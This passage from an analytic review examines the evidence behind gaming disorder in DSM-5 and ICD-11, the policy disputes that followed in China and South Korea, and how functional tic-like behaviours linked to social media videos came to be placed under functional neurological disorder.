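Withdrawal and tolerance are particularly doubtful criteria. Starcevic describes a pilot study in which people gave up online games for 84 hours. Players with and without the disorder both reported boredom and a desire for stimulation, and cravings fell quickly, especially in those with the disorder. If larger studies confirm this, players probably don't keep playing mainly to avoid withdrawal. Players may also put in longer hours because the next reward in the game takes longer to earn, not because they have developed tolerance and need more play to get the same effect.

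In *Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder*, Castro-Calvo, King and colleagues (2021) asked 29 specialists from around the world to rate the criteria. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts rate statements anonymously, see the others' ratings and then rate again. The panel rated each criterion separately as a feature of the disorder and as a way to tell problem gaming from normal gaming. A criterion passed if at least 80% of the panel called it very or extremely important, and failed if 20% or fewer did.

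| Criterion | Important as a feature of the disorder | Important for telling problem from normal gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | 75.9% | 31.0% |
| Withdrawal | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Tolerance | 6.9% | 10.3% |
| Loss of control | 93.1% | 86.2% |
| Loss of interest | 82.8% | 55.2% |
| Continued use | 89.7% | 82.8% |
| Deception | 10.3% | 17.2% |
| Escape | 24.1% | 10.3% |
| Serious loss | 93.1% | 86.2% |

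Only four of the nine criteria qualified as features of the disorder, but a diagnosis requires any five. A player who meets only the other five can therefore be diagnosed if gaming also causes impairment or distress, while a player who meets only those four cannot.

The panel's ratings are opinions and do not always match data from patients. Starcevic cites a Taiwanese study in which the withdrawal and tolerance criteria classified people correctly 84.6% to 90.0% of the time, although very few of the Delphi panel valued tolerance. The deception criterion did poorly both with the panel and in the Taiwanese study, where its accuracy was about 70%. Griffiths and colleagues caution that a criterion can perform well in a clinical sample and still fail to distinguish troubled players from merely devoted ones.

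### How many people have it

Published prevalence estimates vary so widely that they can't all be measuring the same thing. Przybylski and colleagues (2017), in *Internet Gaming Disorder*, found earlier estimates ranging from 0.2% to 46%. A Saudi survey, *The Prevalence of Video Game Addiction*, classed 62.1% of its participants, aged 12 to 16, as addicted.

Prevalence estimates vary partly because researchers used different questions. To measure preoccupation, one questionnaire asked whether people spent much of their free time on games, while another asked how often they looked forward to their next internet session. Many contented players would say yes to the first question. Researchers also disagreed about how many symptoms should count as a case. Some recruited participants through gaming forums, where devoted players gather, or through online support groups, whose members already have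 difficulties.

Przybylski and colleagues tried to avoid these problems with four surveys totaling 18,932 adults, mostly in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. They published their analysis plans for three of the surveys in advance. Between 1.2% and 2.8% of participants met five or more criteria, but only 0.3% to 1.0% also reported significant distress. In each survey, the distress requirement excluded at least 60% of the people who met five or more criteria, so a study that omits it could report more than twice as many cases.

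People who met the full definition played more than others, but Przybylski and colleagues found no clear difference in their physical, mental or social health. This is limited evidence against a disorder, because only the last survey asked about health, and only about 18 of its 5,777 participants (0.3%) met the full definition. With a group that small, a substantial difference could go undetected.

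The choice of criteria has an equally large effect. In a study of high-risk South Korean adolescents that Castro-Calvo and colleagues cite, 32.4% met the DSM-5 criteria but only 6.4% met the stricter ICD-11 criteria.

There may be no natural boundary between disordered gamers and other gamers that a questionnaire could detect. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms*, an analysis of four representative surveys of German adolescents, reports that symptoms run along a continuum and do not mark off a distinct group. Doctors treat high blood pressure even though it is also on a continuum, but they can base their cut-off on the risk of strokes and heart attacks. Gaming researchers have no comparable outcome on which to base theirs.

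### A separate disorder or a result of others

Many problem gamers also have depression, anxiety or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The most serious challenge to the diagnosis is that these disorders may come first and lead people to play too much. According to Musetti and colleagues, Ferguson and colleagues tested this idea on data from 3,034 adolescents in Singapore. They concluded that problem gaming was better understood as a consequence of other disorders, notably mood disorders and ADHD, than as a separate condition. They argued that the adolescents were using games to cope with low mood.

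Ferguson's team used a structural equation model, which tests how well a proposed set of causal links fits the correlations in the data. A good fit supports the proposed links, but a different set may fit about as well. Even if depression comes first, gaming could still become a disorder in its own right, just as people who start drinking because they are depressed can develop an alcohol problem that needs its own treatment.

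Longitudinal studies offer some support for the diagnosis. According to the review *The Playing Brain*, Gentile and colleagues followed a large group of players aged 8 to 17 for three years. Children who played more later had more attention problems, and the reverse was also true, which suggests that gaming is not just a symptom of poor attention. But this result concerns hours of play, not disorder, and attention problems are only one of the conditions in question. In *A Cross-Lagged Study of Developmental Trajectories of Video Game Engagement*, Krossbakken, Pallesen and colleagues (2018) noted that few long-term studies separated addicted players from those who simply played a lot.

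Follow-up studies give mixed evidence on whether the disorder lasts. Musetti and colleagues cite a study in which 60.4% of the participants with a diagnosis had a different diagnostic status a year later. A six-month study found little sign that the disorder was harming people's lives and no support for treating it as a chronic condition like substance abuse, according to Inverse's *Internet Gamers Shouldn't Be Diagnosed With Mental Disorder, Study Shows*. Yet Vaccaro and Potenza report that many people who seek treatment still have difficulties one to five years later. Differences between the samples probably explain much of this. The one-year study included many mild cases, which may come and go, while people who reach a clinic tend to be worse off. The problem could therefore be short-lived in most players and still be a lasting disorder in a few.

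Defenders also cite brain imaging. Vaccaro and Potenza argue that people with the disorder have similar brain responses to rewards, losses and reminders of the activity as people with gambling and drug problems. Some of this evidence is very limited. Three studies of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, each included only five people with internet addiction.

The better studies compare problem gamers with people who play for a similar number of hours without coming to harm, so time spent gaming cannot explain the results. Problem gamers had weaker cognitive control than these regular players, weaker responses to wins and losses in some brain regions, and a thinner cortex in several places. These findings are evidence against the claim that the diagnosis only picks out enthusiasts.

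The brain-scan evidence is a much weaker reply to Ferguson. Depression or ADHD could produce some of the same differences unless researchers matched the groups for those conditions, and a single scan can't show whether the differences came before the disorder. The few results that bear on timing are mixed. In one study, regular players who later developed the disorder responded unusually strongly to gaming cues after a session, which suggests that some differences precede it. In another, an abnormal brain connection linked to craving returned to normal after successful treatment. Vaccaro and Potenza themselves leave open whether the differences in brain structure are a cause or a consequence of problem gaming.

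### What the provisional label did for research

The association listed the condition to encourage research, and research did increase. *A two-decade bibliometric analysis (2004–2024) of parental factors* counts 389 papers on parenting and internet gaming disorder. Researchers published one or two a year until 2010, and output accelerated after 2013. The annual count rose from 23 in 2019 to 42 in 2020 and 70 in 2024. The analysis attributes this growth to the disorder's official recognition.

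The publication counts cannot show that the label caused the growth in research, although the timing fits. Research on gaming was already growing before 2013, which is why the committee had more than 250 publications to read. The sharpest jump came seven years after the listing, in the first year of the pandemic and just after WHO had adopted its own gaming diagnosis. A search for "internet gaming disorder" is also likely to miss older papers that called the same problem "game addiction", and this alone would make output seem to rise sharply after the name changed.

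Other fields grew in a similar way without a new diagnosis. *Positive Organizational Psychology in Nursing Education* reports no more than 35 papers a year on its subject through 2013, then a steady rise to 92 in 2019 and 280 in 2022. By contrast, *Revealing the Intellectual Structure and Evolution of Digital Addiction Research* reports a gradual increase from 1997 and a peak in 2020 and 2021 that may reflect the pandemic. To isolate the label's effect, someone would have to compare research on gaming with research on a similar problem that DSM-5 left out, such as compulsive social media use, and search for both under all their names. Nobody appears to have done this, or to have counted research grants before and after 2013.

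The label had a clearer effect on how researchers measured the problem. By 2013 they had developed 18 questionnaires for video game addiction, with no standard criteria. Within about two years, several new questionnaires followed the DSM-5 list. *The Conceptualisation and Measurement of DSM-5 Internet Gaming Disorder* (2014) introduced one of these, the IGD-20 Test. Petry's group wrote one question for each criterion and translated the set into ten languages. General growth in publishing would not explain why so many researchers began asking about the same nine criteria.

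Asking the same questions across studies makes them easier to compare, but it can also make an early guess harder to revise. Starcevic argues that the addiction model discouraged researchers from testing other explanations, such as that people play to cope or to meet needs that the rest of their lives do not. A questionnaire built from the nine criteria cannot detect a sign that they omit. When Castro-Calvo and colleagues let their panel of experts suggest additions, one was damage to health, such as serious loss of sleep or marked changes in weight. Of the experts, 86.2% supported including it as a feature of the disorder, a higher share than supported six of the nine official criteria.

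## Gaming disorder in ICD-11 and the policies that followed

In May 2019, the World Health Organization's member states approved gaming disorder as a full diagnosis with its own code, 6C51. Six years earlier, the American Psychiatric Association had included internet gaming disorder in DSM-5 only as a provisional condition. WHO relied on much of the same disputed research, but it gave more weight to doctors' reports that people were already coming to them for help.

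### From expert meetings to a code

WHO began holding yearly expert meetings on gaming in 2014, in cities including Tokyo, Seoul, Hong Kong and Istanbul. Musetti and colleagues count 66 participants from 25 countries, who worked under rules on conflicts of interest. They recommended a diagnosis, and WHO put it in the public draft of ICD-11, according to Musetti and colleagues in 2015. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, adopted ICD-11 on 25 May 2019, and it took effect in January 2022.

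Vladimir Poznyak, WHO's expert on addictive behaviours, told Humphreys that the decision rested on the experts' conclusions and on rising demand for treatment. At Susumu Higuchi's addiction centre in Japan, for example, gaming was the main problem for 241 of the 269 patients in treatment for internet addiction. A clinic in Geneva had 43 such patients out of 110. One young man there had dropped out of school and refused to leave his room, where he played for 18 hours a day until he developed blood clots in his legs.

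Nobody disputes that he needed help. But a severely depressed man might also shut himself in his room and play games all day, so patient numbers can't show that gaming is the illness. The experts had to judge from the research whether it is.

### The definition, and a player who meets only one manual's criteria

For a diagnosis of gaming disorder, a person must have all three of these features:

- impaired control over gaming, such as when to start, how long to play and when to stop
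- giving gaming increasing priority over other interests and daily activities
- continuing to play, or playing more, despite harmful consequences

The pattern must also cause marked distress or significant impairment in areas such as family life, education or work. It normally has to last twelve months, but a clinician can diagnose a severe case after about six. The clinician has to rule out other explanations, such as a manic episode, and cannot diagnose anyone just for playing a lot. The ICD's name for the condition, unlike the DSM's, also covers offline games.

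WHO's definition of gaming disorder in ICD-11 leaves out four of the nine DSM-5 criteria: withdrawal, tolerance, deception and escape. The same person can therefore meet the criteria in one manual but not the other.

Tom, a hypothetical 19-year-old student, plans to play video games for two hours most evenings but plays for seven. Over the past fourteen months, he has given up swimming and seeing his friends. He kept playing as his marks fell, and in June he failed his first year at university. But he doesn't think about games during lectures, and he was cheerful on a two-week camping trip without them. His hours have not increased, and he has never lied about them. He plays because he enjoys it, not to forget his worries.

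Tom has gaming disorder under ICD-11 because he has all three features and serious impairment. Under DSM-5 he meets four criteria (loss of control, loss of interest, continued use and serious loss), one short of the five he needs.

A few changes would reverse the result. Suppose Tom can stop whenever he means to and still swims twice a week, but he thinks about games all day, gets irritable without them, needs ever longer sessions, lies to his parents about his hours and plays to escape his anxiety. If this distresses him, he qualifies under DSM-5 but not under ICD-11, because he can still control his gaming.

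Some evidence supports WHO's narrower choice. Musetti and colleagues describe a study in which Adamkovic and colleagues mapped how strongly symptoms were connected to one another in 2,846 young adults who played games and 746 esports players. Loss of control and continued use despite problems were at the centre of most of the maps, which came from many different versions of the analysis. ICD-11 requires both features, while a DSM-5 diagnosis is possible without either.

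Floros and Mylona, cited in the same review, also criticize WHO for borrowing. They point out that the ICD-11 criteria for gaming and gambling disorder are practically identical, and they found no clear justification for applying the gambling criteria to gaming.

### A field test in China

In *The Clinical Consistency and Utility of ICD-11 Diagnostic Guidelines for Gaming Disorder*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether psychiatrists who use the same definition reach the same diagnosis. They studied 200 students aged 15 to 18 at a vocational school in Hebei province, deliberately choosing many with high scores on an internet addiction questionnaire. Seven psychiatrists worked in changing pairs. One interviewed the student while the other observed, and each then made a diagnosis independently under both manuals.

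Under ICD-11, each psychiatrist could choose gaming disorder, "hazardous gaming" (a risky pattern that is not a disorder) or neither. The pairs agreed on 156 of the 200 students. Corrected for chance, this gives a kappa of 0.545, compared with 0.622 for the DSM-5 criteria. Both figures are respectable for psychiatry, but the test was easy because the two psychiatrists heard the same answers on the same day. The DSM-5 field trials used separate interviews.

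The disagreements also all went in one direction. The interviewers diagnosed gaming disorder in 29 students, and the observers diagnosed the same 29 and another 28. Because the psychiatrists took turns in the two roles, differences in leniency between them are unlikely to explain this, and the design offers no obvious explanation. Of the 57 students whom at least one psychiatrist diagnosed, nearly half did not have the disorder according to the other psychiatrist in the room.

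The two manuals agreed with each other much better than the psychiatrists did. Each student received two ratings, 400 in all, and the manuals gave different results in 20 of them:

| | Internet gaming disorder (DSM-5) | No DSM-5 diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| **Gaming disorder (ICD-11)** | 72 | 14 |
| **No ICD-11 diagnosis** | 6 | 308 |

So players like Tom exist, but they were uncommon in this sample. ICD-11 also produced slightly more diagnoses than DSM-5, 86 against 78, although researchers usually describe it as the stricter of the two. In an earlier study of high-risk South Korean adolescents, DSM-5 produced five times as many cases as ICD-11. Part of the difference between the studies may come from the Chinese procedure, in which the same psychiatrist applied both sets of criteria after one interview. A psychiatrist who had already decided that a student was ill would probably favor a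 diagnosis under both.

The psychiatrists said in 94.8% of ratings that the new guidelines gave enough information to separate the disorder from normal gaming, and in 70.8% that the guidelines would help with prognosis. But the study had recruited doctors with an interest in the subject, and it did not follow the students to see whether any prognosis was right.

### A diagnosis that changes within a year

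Hong and colleagues followed people with the diagnosis and found that it had changed for 60.4% of them a year later. Musetti and colleagues add that the overall rate of the disorder stayed about the same. In a group with 100 cases, about 60 people would have lost the diagnosis and about 60 others would have gained it. Two surveys a year apart would show about the same prevalence but not this turnover.

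Stability over time is one of the validators that Kendler and colleagues weighted most heavily, so this is a poor result for the diagnosis. The sample's many mild cases explain some of the instability, and ADHD may have contributed. Measurement error could account for a good deal more. If two psychiatrists in the same room often disagree about a student, two assessments a year apart will differ for some people who have not changed.

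Requiring every feature also makes a diagnosis fragile. Suppose each of the three ICD-11 features had an 80% chance of still being present after a year, independently of the others. The chance that all three remained would be:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

In practice the features tend to persist or fade together, which would raise the figure. Still, a patient who meets seven DSM-5 criteria can lose two and keep the diagnosis, while a patient diagnosed under ICD-11 loses it if any required feature fades. ICD-11 requires both loss of interest and loss of control, which were the least stable criteria in Hong's study, changing in 60.7% and 55.7% of cases.

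A longer South Korean study has become part of the political argument. The Korea Creative Content Agency, a government body that promotes games and other industries, followed more than 1,800 children and adults for five years. According to The Asia Business Daily's *KCCA*, nobody stayed in the "excessive immersion" group the whole time. The agency's researchers concluded that excessive gaming usually resolves by itself and cannot be a disease.

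The conclusion goes well beyond the finding. ICD-11 requires twelve months of symptoms, not five years, so someone could be seriously ill for two years and recover before the study ended. The researchers also required gaming to be the only influence on the problem and medical treatment to be the only way to recover. Depression would meet none of these requirements. Together with Hong's study, this one suggests that many heavy players recover without treatment. A clinic's patients may therefore improve whether or not its methods work, so the clinic needs an untreated comparison group to find out whether they do.

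### The dispute among researchers

WHO's draft set off a long argument in the *Journal of Behavioral Addictions*. In 2017 the games scholar Espen Aarseth and colleagues, including Antonius van Rooij, published an open letter opposing the new diagnosis. They argued that the research was of low quality, that the criteria relied too heavily on those for drugs and gambling, and that experts did not agree on the symptoms or how to assess them. They also feared that a moral panic, or exaggerated public alarm about gaming, could lead doctors to diagnose too readily and could stigmatise millions of children who play games as part of a healthy life. In a 2018 paper, van Rooij and colleagues called the scientific basis weak and urged caution.

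John Saunders and colleagues, and later Hans-Jürgen Rumpf and colleagues, replied that patients were already suffering serious harm. They argued that without a diagnosis, health systems would find it harder to treat patients, train staff and plan prevention. They saw the risk of overdiagnosis as a reason to write careful criteria rather than leave the condition out. Musetti and colleagues note that most psychiatrists and clinical psychologists supported the diagnosis, while the opponents came mainly from media psychology.

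The two sides had different people in mind. Clinicians see players who are in trouble, whereas media researchers mostly study the general public, in which healthy players far outnumber the rest. Suppose 1% of 10,000 players have the disorder, and an assessment detects all of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would flag 100 players who have the disorder and 198 who don't. In a clinic where half the patients have the disorder, the same assessment would wrongly flag only one patient for every 50 it flagged correctly. The diagnosis could therefore be useful in a clinic but do harm in a school screening programme.

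Stigma is harder to assess because both sides mostly argued from what they expected to happen. *Moral panic and gaming disorder* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tried to study the moral panic itself by surveying 2,000 South Koreans. Respondents who had negative views of young people, or felt a strong duty to protect them from media threats, tended to think worse of games. Those who thought worse of games were more likely to support treating problem gaming as a disease. Christopher Ferguson, a prominent critic of the diagnosis, is one of the paper's four authors.

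The survey helps explain public support for the diagnosis, but it doesn't show whether the public is wrong. Someone who has watched a nephew fail at school may have good reason to dislike games. Because the answers all came from one survey, they also cannot show whether attitudes to the young shaped attitudes to games or the reverse. The respondents were members of the public, not the experts who advised WHO.

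### Who stood to gain or lose

The games industry had an interest in the outcome. The Entertainment Software Association, its American trade body, said in 2019 that "common sense and objective research prove video games are not addictive" and urged WHO to reverse course. European developers raised similar concerns. The research did not prove either that video games are addictive or that they are not.

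Clinicians had interests too, though people mention them less often. In *Public health approaches and policy changes after the inclusion of gaming disorder*, Long, Bhad and colleagues (2022) list the benefits they expected from the diagnosis, including research, specialised services, staff training and, in some countries, insurance payments for treatment. They were researchers and clinicians in addiction medicine and committee members of its international society, so some of these benefits would go to their own field. Patients might also benefit. Researchers who had built careers on studying games as culture had an interest in opposing the diagnosis.

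A university foundation estimated that adopting the diagnosis in South Korea would cost the country's game industry 8.8 trillion won over two years and might eliminate 80,000 jobs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Introducing Disease Code for Game Addiction... Persuasion Comes First*. The Korea Times (2024) put the industry's value at 20 trillion won, so the loss would be more than a fifth of two years' sales. A diagnosis that applies to a small minority of players seems unlikely to do that much damage unless it led to strict regulation or scared away many customers. Nobody has been able to check the forecast in South Korea, because the country has not adopted the diagnosis.

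### Clinics and limits before and after 2019

Several of the measures that people associate with gaming disorder are older than the diagnosis:

| Year | Measure | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | A Geneva hospital programme begins treating internet-use disorders | Before the label |
| 2007 | China requires online games to cut minors' rewards after long sessions | Before the label |
| 2011 | Japan's first internet addiction programme opens | Before the label |
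| 2011 | South Korea bans online games for under-16s at night | Before the label |
| November 2019 | China sets daily time limits for minors | After adoption |
| 2020 | China publishes clinical guidelines that cover gaming disorder | After adoption |
| 2021 | China restricts minors to three hours in a normal week | After adoption |

Japan already had 84 internet addiction programmes by June 2019, when the new diagnosis was only days old. Britain's National Health Service opened a specialist gaming clinic in London that October. WHO's decision may have helped justify the London clinic, but patients in many places were seeking help before the diagnosis existed. WHO had used this demand for treatment to justify the diagnosis, so it is hard to count the clinics as a result of it.

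Long and colleagues say that the Chinese authorities restricted minors' play before WHO acted, in response to public concern. They credit the diagnosis with the more modest effect of making it much easier to produce technical guidance for doctors. A national expert consensus on prevention and treatment appeared in 2019, and clinical guidelines followed a year later. Training was still small in scale and confined to a few big cities.

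China tightened its limits on minors' gaming time after WHO added gaming disorder to ICD-11, but its policy of limiting that time was already more than a decade old. From November 2019, people under 18 could play online games for 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays, and not at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., only on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. The timing alone does not show that WHO's decision led to either change.

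It is also unclear whether the limits worked. In 2023 David Zendle and colleagues published an analysis of more than seven billion hours of play in China from before and after the 2019 rule. They found no evidence that heavy gaming had declined. An account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in any given week after the rule as before it. However, the data did not include players' ages, so a drop in play among minors could have been offset by a rise among adults. Minors could also have borrowed adults' accounts. The study covered only part of the market and did not test the much tighter 2021 limit. It also measured hours of play, which are not enough for a diagnosis under ICD-11.

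Other countries did less, according to the national accounts Long and colleagues collected. Italy included screening and education on gaming disorder in its 2020–2025 prevention plan. Switzerland had treated excessive gaming as a public concern since 2012. Australia had no national strategy, India had few clinics for behavioural addictions, and the United States had no national guideline for diagnosing or treating the disorder.

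### South Korea's unfinished decision

South Korea has argued about the diagnosis more than any other country, and it began regulating games long before WHO acted. Its best-known restriction, the "shutdown" law, barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., according to Korea Biomedical Review. The law took effect in 2011, two years before the DSM's provisional entry. Lee and colleagues say that research found no benefit from the law for teenagers' sleep or mental health. The ban ended in 2022, after WHO had created the diagnosis.

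South Korea's government split as soon as WHO decided to include gaming disorder in ICD-11. The health ministry supported the diagnosis. The culture ministry, which is responsible for the games industry, held an emergency panel at the National Assembly to oppose it, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *South Korean government split on gaming disorder*. The government then set up a consultative body of officials and outside members to agree on whether to add the code to the Korean Standard Classification of Diseases.

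The Asia Business Daily's *Is Gaming Disorder a Disease?* reports that the body gave up after about six years. At its thirteenth meeting, in February 2025, it decided simply to send each member's opinion to the national statistics office. An official at the National Assembly said the agencies were passing the responsibility to one another, and the final decision would have to come from the Assembly or the president.

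A legal question makes compromise harder. Korea bases its classification on the ICD, and the statistics office reportedly told the final meeting that WHO's rules do not allow a country to adopt some codes and omit others. The Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Disease Code for Gaming Disorder Not Enforced* describes a bill that the opposition lawmaker Kang Yoo-jung proposed in July 2024 to get around this. The bill would have required the statistics office to refer to the ICD but not to follow it.

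Political opposition to the code has since grown. In 2025 a games committee of the Democratic Party, which won the presidency that year, made suspending adoption its first formal recommendation. Inven Global's *Dr. Lee Jang-joo on Gaming Disorder*, an admiring profile of the psychologist who led the committee's work on the issue, also reports that the president publicly denied in October 2025 that games were addictive. Lee Jang-joo said that this had gained time without resolving the issue.

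South Korean patients can get help without the code. *Gamers and Regulators Clash in South Korea Over Game Addiction* (Heewon, 2026), an article in a trade publication that sides with the industry, reports that about 40 of the country's 60 regional addiction centres deal with gaming problems. A players' association objects that the mental health law lists alcohol, drugs, gambling and the internet as addictions, but not games. The health ministry's centres seem able to treat gaming problems under the existing wording, but the lack of a code could still make it harder to count these patients or pay for their treatment elsewhere.

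Reports have given different dates for a decision. Heewon expected South Korea to adopt the code by mid-2026, whereas Daum's *Korea considering making 'game addiction' an official disease* put the next revision of the classification in 2030, to take effect a year later. The question was still open in October 2026, when Lee Jang-joo returned to it in a column for the newspaper 전자신문, *어떤 증거가 나오면 의견을 바꾸겠는가* ("What evidence would change your mind?").

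Lee proposed six tests for the code. Several cover questions already in dispute, such as whether the disorder is separate from depression and whether gaming causes the difficulties or only accompanies them. Another is whether people recover better with a separate disease code than with the support that already exists. South Korea would be a good place to test this, since its centres already treat people without a code. If South Korea adopts the code, a study could compare recovery among the centres' patients before and after the change.

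## Tic-like attacks linked to social media videos, placed under an existing diagnosis

In May 2019, the month WHO's member states approved gaming disorder as a diagnosis, a clinic in Hannover saw the first of a group of patients who had suddenly begun to jerk, throw things and shout odd phrases. All of them had watched the same YouTube channel. Between 2020 and 2022, clinics in many other countries saw similar attacks, mostly in teenage girls and young women. Specialists named the attacks functional tic-like behaviours and mostly diagnosed functional neurological disorder, which was already in both diagnostic manuals. Neither manual gained a new entry for the attacks.

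### Telling the attacks from Tourette syndrome

Many of the patients arrived with a diagnosis of Tourette syndrome, a condition that starts in childhood and causes repeated involuntary movements and sounds, or tics. Gary, Shaw and McGuire (2026), in *A systematic review to characterize functional tic-like behaviors*, compared the two conditions across 39 studies. The typical differences are:

| | Tourette syndrome | Functional tic-like behaviours |
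|---|---|---|
| Onset | Gradual, in childhood | Abrupt, usually after age 12 |
| Main symptoms | Simple tics, such as blinking or throat clearing | Complex movements, words and whole phrases |
| Spread | From the face and head downward | No regular order |
| Swearing and self-injury | In a minority | Common |
| Sex | Mostly boys | Mostly girls and young women |
| Tic medication | A standard treatment | Rarely helps |

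The largest series is an international registry of 294 patients from ten specialist centres in eight countries. Their median age was 14, 87% were female, and in 70% the symptoms peaked within a month. *Differentiating tics and functional tic-like behaviours in children and young people* (Liang, Pronin and colleagues, 2026) describes patients at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The median age at onset was 13 in the 40 patients with functional attacks alone and 5 in the 64 with Tourette syndrome alone. Another 23 had both.

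The distinction matters most for treatment. In the registry, four common tic drugs failed to help 73% to 89% of the patients who took them. The Hannover clinic also looked back at 71 people who had both Tourette syndrome and functional attacks. Doctors had labelled nearly half of them "treatment-resistant", and 10% had had electrodes implanted in their brains for deep brain stimulation before anyone recognised the functional attacks.

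### The German patients and a new name

A young man with Tourette syndrome launched the YouTube channel *Gewitter im Kopf* ("thunderstorm in the brain") in February 2019, and it had a million subscribers within three months. *Stop that! It's not Tourette's*, a 2021 paper by the Hannover specialists Müller-Vahl, Pisarenko and colleagues, described patients who shouted the same things he did, including "flying sharks" and the German word for chips. Some threw pens at school or crushed eggs in the kitchen, as he had.

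Müller-Vahl and colleagues proposed the term "mass social media-induced illness". It adapts the older idea of mass sociogenic illness, in which symptoms with no physical cause spread through a group of people who share beliefs about them. Earlier outbreaks had involved people who could see and hear one another, such as the 19 young people who developed tic-like symptoms around a high school in Le Roy, New York, in 2011 and 2012. The German patients did not know each other. The researchers thought a plain functional diagnosis would miss this, especially since functional tics had previously been rare.

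A year later, Fremer, Szejko and colleagues (2022) gave a fuller account in *Mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior*, based on interviews with 32 of the 44 patients the clinic had diagnosed by then. They were aged 11 to 53, and half were female. Fifteen also had Tourette syndrome, 15 had experienced bullying, and all but two had other psychiatric symptoms. For 22 patients, the interviewers identified a stressful event around the time the attacks began, such as a family conflict or a change of school.

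Conelea, Bervoets and colleagues (2022), a group of researchers, clinicians and people with tics, sharply criticized the new name in *A Call for Caution*. They pointed out that Müller-Vahl's group had given no figures for how often such cases occurred before and during the pandemic. The group had also blamed climate anxiety and "post-modern society" without data on either. Conelea and colleagues feared that the title of Müller-Vahl's paper and its talk of attention-seeking would encourage people to think that patients were faking, and they reported that people with tics were already being accused of this online.

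### Why specialists kept the existing diagnosis

Functional neurological disorder covers symptoms such as weakness, tremor or seizures that are real and involuntary but do not match any recognised neurological disease. DSM-5-TR also gives its older name, conversion disorder, and ICD-11 calls it dissociative neurological symptom disorder. Doctors once had to find a psychological stressor to diagnose it. DSM-5 dropped that requirement, so they can now diagnose it without deciding what triggered the symptoms.

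This made it much easier to use than the German term, which names a cause. In the registry, 57% of patients had seen tic-related content on social media before they fell ill. A diagnosis of social media-induced illness would have left out most of the others, although they needed much the same care. Functional tics also existed before TikTok. The Hannover clinic saw its 71 patients with both conditions between 2002 and 2021, and it deliberately excluded anyone whose attacks it linked to social media.

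In 2022, the European Society for the Study of Tourette Syndrome proposed diagnostic criteria outside the manuals. The three major criteria are onset after age 12, rapid development, and at least four of nine typical features. The two minor criteria are psychiatric problems, particularly anxiety and depression, and a history of other functional symptoms. Watching videos of tics is not a criterion. A definite diagnosis requires all three major criteria, and a probable one requires two major criteria and one minor.

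The existing category was convenient but is an imperfect fit. Both manuals require a "positive sign", a finding that is incompatible with neurological disease. During a functional seizure, for example, the brain's electrical activity stays normal. Andersen, Cavanna and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Examination of the Clinical Diagnosis of Functional Tic-like Behaviors*, observe that nobody has found a reliable positive sign for tic-like attacks. Inconsistent symptoms are often a clue to a functional disorder, but ordinary tics also come and go, and distraction can stop them.

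Andersen and colleagues also suspect circular reasoning. If doctors diagnose functional attacks partly because a patient is a teenage girl with anxiety, a study of the diagnosed patients will find many anxious teenage girls. Most of the studies did not report how doctors made the diagnosis. Conelea and colleagues add that research on Tourette syndrome has mostly involved boys, and that tics in girls tend to start later and be more complex. Some of the girls with "functional" attacks may therefore have had a form of Tourette syndrome that doctors rarely recognise.

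Liang and colleagues answer part of this objection, since their clinic made its diagnoses before the European criteria existed. But the doctors there presumably already had a typical patient in mind. Earlier research that Liang and colleagues cite found that experts' agreement is no better than "fair" when they have only the symptoms to go on.

Placing functional tic-like attacks under an existing diagnosis also made them harder to measure. They share a DSM code with functional tremor, so researchers had to build a registry to study them, and it contains only people who reached a specialist.

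### What part the videos played

The shared phrases are the best evidence that the videos influenced the symptoms. Fremer and colleagues recorded 471 different sounds, words and phrases from 32 people. Seven patients shouted the word for chips, and 17 had given their condition an old-fashioned German first name, as the YouTuber had. They are unlikely to have all thought of this independently. The overlap in common German swear words means little, because these would turn up in any collection of that size.

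The sex ratio is also consistent with this. Müller-Vahl and colleagues suggested that Germany had as many male patients as female because its best-known performer was a man, while the most influential one in English was a young woman. A household survey of 9,253 people in Germany found 33 probable cases, about three-quarters of them male, but it relied on self-reports, and Gary and colleagues rate its quality as low.

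All 32 German patients fell ill after the channel started, but this is weaker evidence of a link to the videos than it looks, because the study only included people who had watched the channel. The timing does show that the pandemic did not start the German cases, since 19 of the patients fell ill before COVID-19 reached Germany. The pandemic could still explain much of the later rise there and in other countries.

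Reported exposure to tic content varies widely, from 18% of 22 patients in a Sydney series to 50% of 105 in Birmingham, England, and 100% of 20 in an early series in Calgary, Canada. In Denmark, 27 of the first 28 patients had seen such content, but only 30 of 53 had in a later series that included 23 of the same people. If both Danish studies counted exposure the same way, only about a quarter of the 30 newer patients had seen it.

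Even a high figure means little without a comparison group. If 60% of all teenagers in a city watch tic videos and the videos have no effect, about 60% of the teenagers with tic-like attacks will have watched them. In a Calgary study that made this comparison, the 35 patients with tic-like attacks had not seen significantly more tic content than people with Tourette syndrome or people without tics.

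This result fits least well with the theory that videos caused the attacks, but it doesn't refute it. The sample was small, and this kind of comparison could not detect an effect if nearly every young person had seen the videos. Some patients also look for tic videos because they already have tics. In North Carolina, two of the 16 patients with information on exposure had seen such videos only after their attacks began.

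The rival explanations also have gaps. Pandemic stress was common, and one American centre saw an increase in functional movement disorders in general, most often tremor, which videos of tics can hardly explain. But stress does not explain why people in Germany who did not know each other shouted about flying sharks.

Prior anxiety probably made people more vulnerable, since 66% of the registry patients had an anxiety disorder. But many teenagers were anxious before 2019, so anxiety alone can't explain the sudden rise in cases. It also may not distinguish these patients from other patients of their age. Danish researchers compared their 53 patients with 200 Tourette patients and found that, after adjusting for age and sex, psychiatric disorders were about equally common in both groups.

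Selective referral could have made the wave look bigger than it was, because publicity sends more patients to specialists and teaches doctors what to look for. Figures from a Boston clinic suggest that this does not explain the whole increase. New functional cases there rose from 2 before the pandemic to 17 afterwards, while cases of ordinary tics stayed about the same, at 114 and 112. Both should have risen if publicity had brought in more people with tics of every kind, and ordinary cases would probably have fallen if doctors had merely relabelled them as functional. However, 17 patients is a small number, and publicity might still have brought in people with functional attacks who would otherwise have stayed at home.

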